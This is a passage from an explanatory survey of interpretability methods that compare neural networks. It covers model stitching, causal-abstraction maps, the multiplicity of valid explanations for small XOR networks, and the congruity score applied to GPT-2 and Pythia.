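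The lopsided pattern makes sense if joins depend on how easily the class can be read from a layer. An early layer contains more information about the image than a late one, but a linear map can't extract the class from it yet, whereas the classes are well separated by a late layer.

### High accuracy with unfamiliar activations

Comparing two ways of training the connecting layer helps test the hacking explanation. Task-loss matching, the usual method, trains the layer to make the joined network perform well on its task. Direct matching trains it to reproduce the activations that B's own early layers would give for the same input. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on networks with different random seeds. On the residual network ResNet-20, task-loss matching gave nearly perfect accuracy, while direct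 matching worked at many layers but failed badly at others.

They also started from the best direct match and continued training on the task. As the joined network's answers improved, its activations moved further from B's. In another experiment they joined a network to itself and penalized high CKA between the original and the transformed activations. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, the average CKA after joining separately trained residual networks was 0.92.

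Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether joins could identify matching layers in ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same position in another network. The table shows how often each method chose the right layer.

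| Method | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, judged by accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
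| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as less similar to itself than to a different layer. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize activations that a layer wouldn't normally produce. After task-loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the joined activations from B's own almost perfectly, even when the joined network was very accurate. This supports the hacking explanation. With direct matching, accurate joined networks also had normal-looking activations.

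### Colours, random noise and birdsong

Even if the activations look normal, A and B may have based their answers on different cues. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, using one colour for each digit so that either shape or colour gave the answer. They trained one network on images with random colours, so it learned only from shape, and another on images with random digits, so it learned only from colour.

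They then joined the colour network's early layers to the shape network's late layers, using images in which both cues were available. The combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, wherever they made the join.

A defender of stitching could object that the colour network may have passed on shape information it didn't use itself, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. They trained a network on plain coloured squares and joined it to one trained on grey digits, using the coloured squares to train and test the connecting layer. The digit network scored 99.0% on digits, and the joined network scored 100% on colours at every layer.

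They also replaced A's activations with random noise. For each class, they chose a random vector and made thousands of slightly different copies of it. Late layers of a network trained on ImageNet classified these copies with 100% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the same network on real photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the noise was joined before the first two blocks.

Joining an ImageNet network to one trained to identify birds by their songs also worked, but only when the join was just before the final classifier. The joined network scored 88.4% on ten classes of photographs, while the birdsong network scored 78.0% on songs.

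Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to well-separated clusters. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and the activations for ten classes form ten tight clusters. The centres of the clusters will almost always point in independent directions, so a linear map can send each centre to any chosen point, such as B's typical activations for a 7. Widening the noise clusters reduced the accuracy, as this explanation predicts. Smith and colleagues also joined a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 0 had to be classified as a 1. This worked, especially in later layers.

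The experiments with colours alone, noise and birdsong go beyond standard stitching, because the connecting layer learns a task that B was never trained on. They don't show that Bansal and colleagues' networks relied on different cues. But the join between the colour and shape networks used the standard procedure. Ordinary data often contain several cues that predict the same answer, so a researcher can't tell from a successful join which of them A passed on.

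The results also weaken the claim that a join can show which representation is better. The shape network's early layers improved the colour network at some layers, and the colour network's early layers improved the shape network. If higher accuracy showed a better representation, each network's would have to be better than the other's. Joining the shape network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the connecting layer did more than align the two halves.

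### Matching activations directly

Direct matching rules out the label-shifting trick because it never uses the labels, and it makes it much harder to succeed with activations that B never normally receives. But it is sometimes too strict, because it penalizes even differences from B's activations that B's later layers would ignore. It also concentrates on the directions in which activations vary most, which may not determine the answer.

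*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used direct matching on language models of different sizes from the same family. Joining the early layers of Gemma-2 2B to the late layers of Gemma-2 9B raised the larger model's prediction loss from 2.36 to 3.28, which is like going from choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 27. The joined model also did worse than the smaller model alone, which had a loss of 2.52. Joining GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the smaller model's 3.07.

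Chen and colleagues see this as support for weak universality, but think the models still differ in how they use their activations. The best evidence is that some findings transferred between models. They mapped the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model into the space of a 70-million-parameter one. A classifier trained on the smaller model then worked about as well as one trained on the larger model. They also took directions that make the smaller Gemma model answer in another language and transferred them to the larger one, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

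### Testing what A ignores

Direct matching can still miss that A and B rely on different cues. If every 7 has a red background, the connecting layer can learn to map A's activations for red to B's typical activations for a 7. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) addresses this by training the connecting layer on images that A doesn't distinguish from the originals.

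1. Take a training image, such as a red 7, and start a new image from random noise.
2. Adjust the new image's pixels until A's early layers respond to it almost exactly as they do to the red 7.
3. Show the new image to B, and train the connecting layer to reproduce B's response to it.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its class probabilities agree with B's.

If A responds only to colour, the new image may be red without containing a 7, so B's response to it will have little to do with 7s. The connecting layer then learns a map that fails on ordinary images. If A and B ignore the same differences between images, B will respond to the new image much as it does to the original, and the join will still work.

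Athanasiadis and colleagues joined four networks to the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network that learned its features without labels, and one trained to rely on coloured pixels added to the images. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the classifier at deep layers, whether they matched outputs or activations. With the new test, agreement was lower the more a network's training differed from the classifier's, and it fell to chance for the network that relied on coloured pixels. The new test also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist small, deliberate image changes, although the two kinds had seemed compatible under ordinary stitching.

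Athanasiadis and colleagues had no independent measure of similarity, so they judged the new test by whether it ranked the networks as expected from how they were trained. The test therefore doesn't establish which networks are truly alike. They also tried it only on image classifiers.

### What a successful join shows

Almudévar and Ortega show that A's early layers can be joined to B's late layers without a penalty exactly when A's activations contain all the information about the answer that B's do. This result assumes that B's late layers make the best possible use of the activations they receive and that the connecting layer can be any function. A successful join from A to B doesn't show that B's activations contain all the information about the answer that A's do, so researchers need to test both directions. Across 12,459 pairs of layers, Almudévar and Ortega often found that one direction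 worked much better than the other.

If the connecting layer is linear, a successful join also shows that a linear map can convert the information into a form B's late layers can use. But the amount of information may be small. Identifying one of ten classes takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a perfect join on CIFAR-10 shows only that those few bits about each photograph got through.

A failed join is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or training may not have found a connecting layer that works. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy they reach as a lower bound on what is possible. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful for showing that two layers are not similar, because it is so permissive that a failure is informative.

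Even the repaired tests can pass networks that use the same information differently. In the XOR networks, the best direct match sends A's activations for (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, (0.5, 0.5), halfway between B's activations for those inputs. This match recovers only a third of the variance in B's hidden layer, but B's output neuron adds the two values and still gets 1. The test by Athanasiadis and colleagues wouldn't distinguish the networks on these four inputs either, because B gives the same output for the two inputs that A's hidden layer doesn't distinguish. Like an interchange intervention on a whole layer, a join can't show how the computation is divided among the neurons in that layer.

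## Whether a network has one mechanism to compare

Comparing mechanisms assumes that each network has one set of causal steps to find. The dispute over permutation networks gives a reason to doubt this, because two teams described the same kind of network differently and each supported its description with interventions. In very small networks, researchers can test the assumption directly by listing the possible explanations and counting how many pass the usual tests.

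### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, has a single mechanism. The researchers used the two usual methods for finding a mechanism.

One approach is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and kept the 85 circuits that still answered every item correctly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit, and accepted the assignment if the gates' values always matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 accepted interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

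The other route starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers took two XOR formulas, matched their intermediate steps to groups of neurons in every possible way, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 distinct matches that passed every test, including matches for both formulas.

These explanations differ in the algorithm they describe, or in the neurons that implement it. The researchers fixed the level of description in advance, so the differences can't come from one explanation being coarser than another.

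### Why so many explanations pass

The counts are less alarming when we look at the explanations themselves. The researchers list some of them in full for another XOR network of the same size, in which they found 59 circuits and 114,230 readings. One of those circuits has 24 readings. In four of them, the second hidden layer has one neuron, P, that is on when the two inputs are equal, and another, Q, that is on when they differ. These four readings differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron.

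| P | Q | When this happens | NOT P | Q | Q AND NOT P | Q OR NOT P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Inputs are equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Inputs differ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Never | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Never | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four gates fit because P and Q are never both off or both on when the network runs normally. A researcher could separate the readings by forcing P and Q into those two states and observing the output, since each gate would give a different pair of results. So this part of the surplus comes from a weak test that compares gates with activations only on ordinary inputs.

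Some of the remaining explanations are the same algorithm with different labels. For this network, the researchers tested all 56 XOR formulas with interchange interventions, and four passed. The first is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). The second is NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), which is the first with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed in its intermediate steps. The other two formulas are related in the same way. Up to relabelling, then, the network has two algorithms, and the second is the first with a redundant check added.

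The intervention test therefore excluded 52 of the 56 formulas, so it constrains the explanation even though several remain valid. But the first formula passed with its OR step placed in either of two neurons, so a researcher who compared this network with another neuron by neuron could reach different conclusions depending on which placement they had found.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the search on many networks with hidden layers of different widths. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the second. These figures are lower bounds because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

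Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. The researchers kept the width at three neurons and trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. The contravariance principle predicts this if more tasks leave a network of fixed size with less room for redundant parts. The result also suggests that the number of explanations depends on spare capacity as much as on the task. This matters for large models because nobody knows how much spare capacity they have.

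Training networks to a lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

Larger networks can't be searched exhaustively, so the researchers searched part of one. They trained a network with layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output perfectly. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The researchers concede that large language models differ greatly from their networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size has to show why.

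### Maps without limits

All of these searches restrict how an algorithm's variables may correspond to a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what happens without such a restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A researcher uses a reversible map to turn a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns each variable of the algorithm to one or more of these coordinates. To intervene on a variable, the researcher changes its coordinates and reverses the map to get activations the network can use. If the map is a rotation, each coordinate corresponds to a direction in the layer, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

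They prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.

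Algorithm H, which first computes O = a OR b and N = a AND b, passed only 20 of the 32 swaps on XOR network B when each variable was matched to one neuron. No map can pass every swap, because B's hidden activations are identical for (0,0) and (1,1), while H assigns those inputs different values of O and N.

Adding a third hidden neuron that fires only on (1,1) and has an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change B's outputs, but it gives every input its own activations. Because the activations now identify the input, a map can make H pass all 32 swaps. For example, if the base is (1,1) and N takes its value from (1,0), then O is 1, N is 0 and H outputs 1. The map only has to translate this combination into activations that make B's output neuron give 1, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), even though B never produces those activations itself. The researcher can choose suitable activations for every other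 combination in the same way.

A theorem that maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used a small three-layer network for the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Linear maps recovered the expected algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third. Earlier work had taken this difference as evidence about where the network stores its intermediate results. The difference vanished with a more flexible map, itself a reversible neural network. The most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on a network with random weights.

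They found the same on indirect-object sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Among the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the flexible maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and perfectly to models with random weights. A good fit with such maps therefore does not show that a network uses the algorithm. The maps could fit the same algorithm to two networks when neither uses it, so a shared fit is not enough to establish universality.

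The maps did not always succeed. One algorithm for the first task copies one of the four objects and then computes the answer. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests it should fit too. Sutter and colleagues found signs that their maps were too small to learn it.

### The case for restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

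They compare the problem to an older one about probes. A simple probe can miss information that a layer encodes in a complicated way, while a complex probe can learn the task itself, and researchers never agreed on the right complexity. Restricting the maps to simple ones can likewise miss information. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of an activation vector and its identity in the vector's direction, which a linear map would not separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such example in a pretrained large language model.

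Geiger and colleagues also connect the theorem to an older debate. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from a system's physical states to the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program. John Searle made a similar argument. David Chalmers answered that to run a program, a system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror the program's. The new theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments because the mapped interventions do respect the algorithm's causal structure.

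To show what goes wrong, they describe a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. Their circuit checks only the first pair on its own, and computes the final answer separately from all four objects. These two values still determine whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "same", for example, the second pair must match too. A reversible map can therefore translate the circuit's two values into the algorithm's two values, and every intervention comes out as the algorithm predicts. But if we code the values as 1 and −1, the second pair's check is the product of the circuit's two values, which no linear map can compute. Allowing only linear maps therefore gives the answer most people would want, that this circuit doesn't follow the algorithm.

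They see some merit in the permissive definition. With the map, a researcher knows exactly how to control the network in terms of the algorithm, which is much of what we want from a causal explanation. If we only care about one precisely defined set of inputs, they find it hard to see what more to ask for. They restrict the maps because we usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried. The circuit above has no step that checks the second pair, so we have no reason to expect it to work when that pair contains new objects. A system that checks each pair separately only has to apply the same step to new objects.

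This argument is more convincing than an appeal to simplicity, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports it. They trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with other names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the failure. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can therefore rule out some maps without assuming that representations are linear.

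Geiger and colleagues add that the right restriction on maps may differ between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks. The same problem could arise when comparing networks of different designs, because allowing more flexible maps for one design makes it easier to find any given algorithm in those networks.

### Further criteria, or several explanations

Restricting the maps doesn't remove the surplus of explanations for the XOR networks, because those explanations already use simple maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, but the researchers doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a quite different algorithm. They prefer requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues recommend.

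The alternative is to accept that a network can have several good explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This answer works for the relabelled XOR formulas, which make the same prediction for every intervention, but not for the four readings of the output neuron, which predict different results when P and Q are both on.

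Some researchers object that forcing a network into a state it never reaches can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Defenders of such interventions reply that the resulting explanation still lets us predict and control the network. Anyone claiming universality therefore has to specify whether an accurate account of the mechanism, or the ability to predict and control the network, is supposed to carry over to other networks.

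If networks each have several valid explanations, comparing one explanation from each can mislead. Researchers might choose different explanations for identical networks, or an explanation shared by networks that otherwise differ.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Sun and Toneva treat two procedures as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this principle to define a score called congruity, which compares families of networks without requiring a choice of explanation or a description of the procedure.

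1. Find parts of model 1 that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Change them to make two variants, which should follow the same procedure as model 1. Do the same for model 2.
2. Record the variants' activations on the same inputs.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map converts one's activations into the other's, and take the worse of the two directions.
4. Check whether a variant of model 1 is closer to the other variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2. Then make the same check starting from model 2.
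5. Repeat many times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of checks in which a variant was closer to its own family.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the families can't be told apart, a variant is as likely to be closer to the other family as to its own, so both shares are 0.5 and congruity is 1. If every variant is closer to its own family, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. With shares of 0.9 and 0.8, congruity is 0.3.

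The formula can mislead when one family is much more spread out than the other. Suppose all variants of model 1 have nearly the same activations, while each variant of model 2 lies at a distance of 1 from them. If the variants of model 2 differ from model 1 in unrelated directions, they are about 1.4 from one another. Variants of model 1 are then always closer to their own family, so p₁ is 1, and variants of model 2 are always closer to model 1, so p₂ is 0. This gives a congruity of 1, although the two families are easy to tell apart. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such cases.

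### Calibration on hand-written algorithms

Sun and Toneva tested the score on the six hand-written procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. One procedure sorts the list and checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another sorts it and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. One of the two counting procedures replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, then looks for duplicate counts.

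The 100 variants of each procedure had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048. The researchers trained each variant so that swapping its activations had the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the hand-written transformer.

All 600 models scored above 96%, but their functions are not quite identical. The procedure that checks for equal gaps, as Sun and Toneva describe it, would also accept a list of one number repeated ten times, such as ten 3s, because all its gaps are zero. Only ten of the ten billion possible lists are like this, so a random test would almost never include one, but someone who knew the procedure could find one at once.

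Congruity was high between models that shared a procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, because the four sorting procedures share their first step. Sun and Toneva suggest treating congruity as a matter of degree, but whether 0.43 counts as "the same algorithm" still depends on whether the question is about sorting in general or about each step.

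They also prove that researchers have to choose a level of description, since any two models with equal outputs match at the coarsest level. In their method, researchers set the level by deciding which changes to allow in the first step.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then applied congruity to the task of completing a sentence with the indirect object. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. They also compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next word of ordinary text.

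| Comparison | Average congruity |
|---|---|
| Different sorting procedures | 0.43 |
| Sorting and counting | 0.01 |
| Models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, indirect object | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| GPT-2 and Pythia, indirect object | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 on parts of speech and on next-word prediction | 0.48 |

Sun and Toneva take the high scores within families to mean that researchers could learn how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model does the task by studying the 160-million-parameter one. The circuit studies by Tigges and colleagues support this, since they found the same steps at every size. The high scores are also good evidence that congruity isn't just a measure of size.

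The low score between families is harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and layer arrangement, and either difference could move the activations apart even if both models complete the sentences by the same three steps. GPT-2 doing two different tasks scored 0.48 (last row of the table), while GPT-2 and Pythia doing the same task scored 0.13. The researchers prepared these comparisons differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that congruity partly measures whether the activations come from the same network.

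Predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation was more congruent with naming parts of speech than next-word prediction in general was, but predicting articles and prepositions was not. Sun and Toneva had expected this because they think brackets and final punctuation depend mostly on grammar, while the choice of an article depends on meaning.

### What congruity assumes

The method requires researchers to know which parts of a model don't matter for the task. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because researchers can score the parts one at a time. But a part that seems idle may be a backup, like the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers remove the name-mover heads. Altering such a head would produce a variant that behaves the same on the task but lacks part of the mechanism.

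For pretrained models, the variants are also copies of one network with some parts altered, so they may be close to one another for reasons unrelated to their procedure. The calibration doesn't test this, because the researchers trained each of its variants as a separate network.

Finally, congruity assumes that a linear map is the right way to compare activations. Sun and Toneva say that other measures could replace it, but a flexible enough measure would find any two networks similar, just as flexible maps fit any algorithm. They prove bounds that show when the linear comparison is informative. In simplified form, one of them is

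distance between procedures ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

The distance between two procedures is the distance between their sets of implementations, and each procedure's κ is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. Similar activations are good evidence that two models share a procedure if all its implementations are similar, but they guarantee little if its implementations differ greatly, because κ is then large. Under the opposite bound, very different activations imply different procedures, provided that small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in its activations. Nobody has measured κ for a large language model.

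Testing models that have the same architecture but are known to use different procedures would show how much of the score reflects the procedure. The Pythia models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track permutations would suit this test, because some learned the associative procedure and others the parity-associative one.
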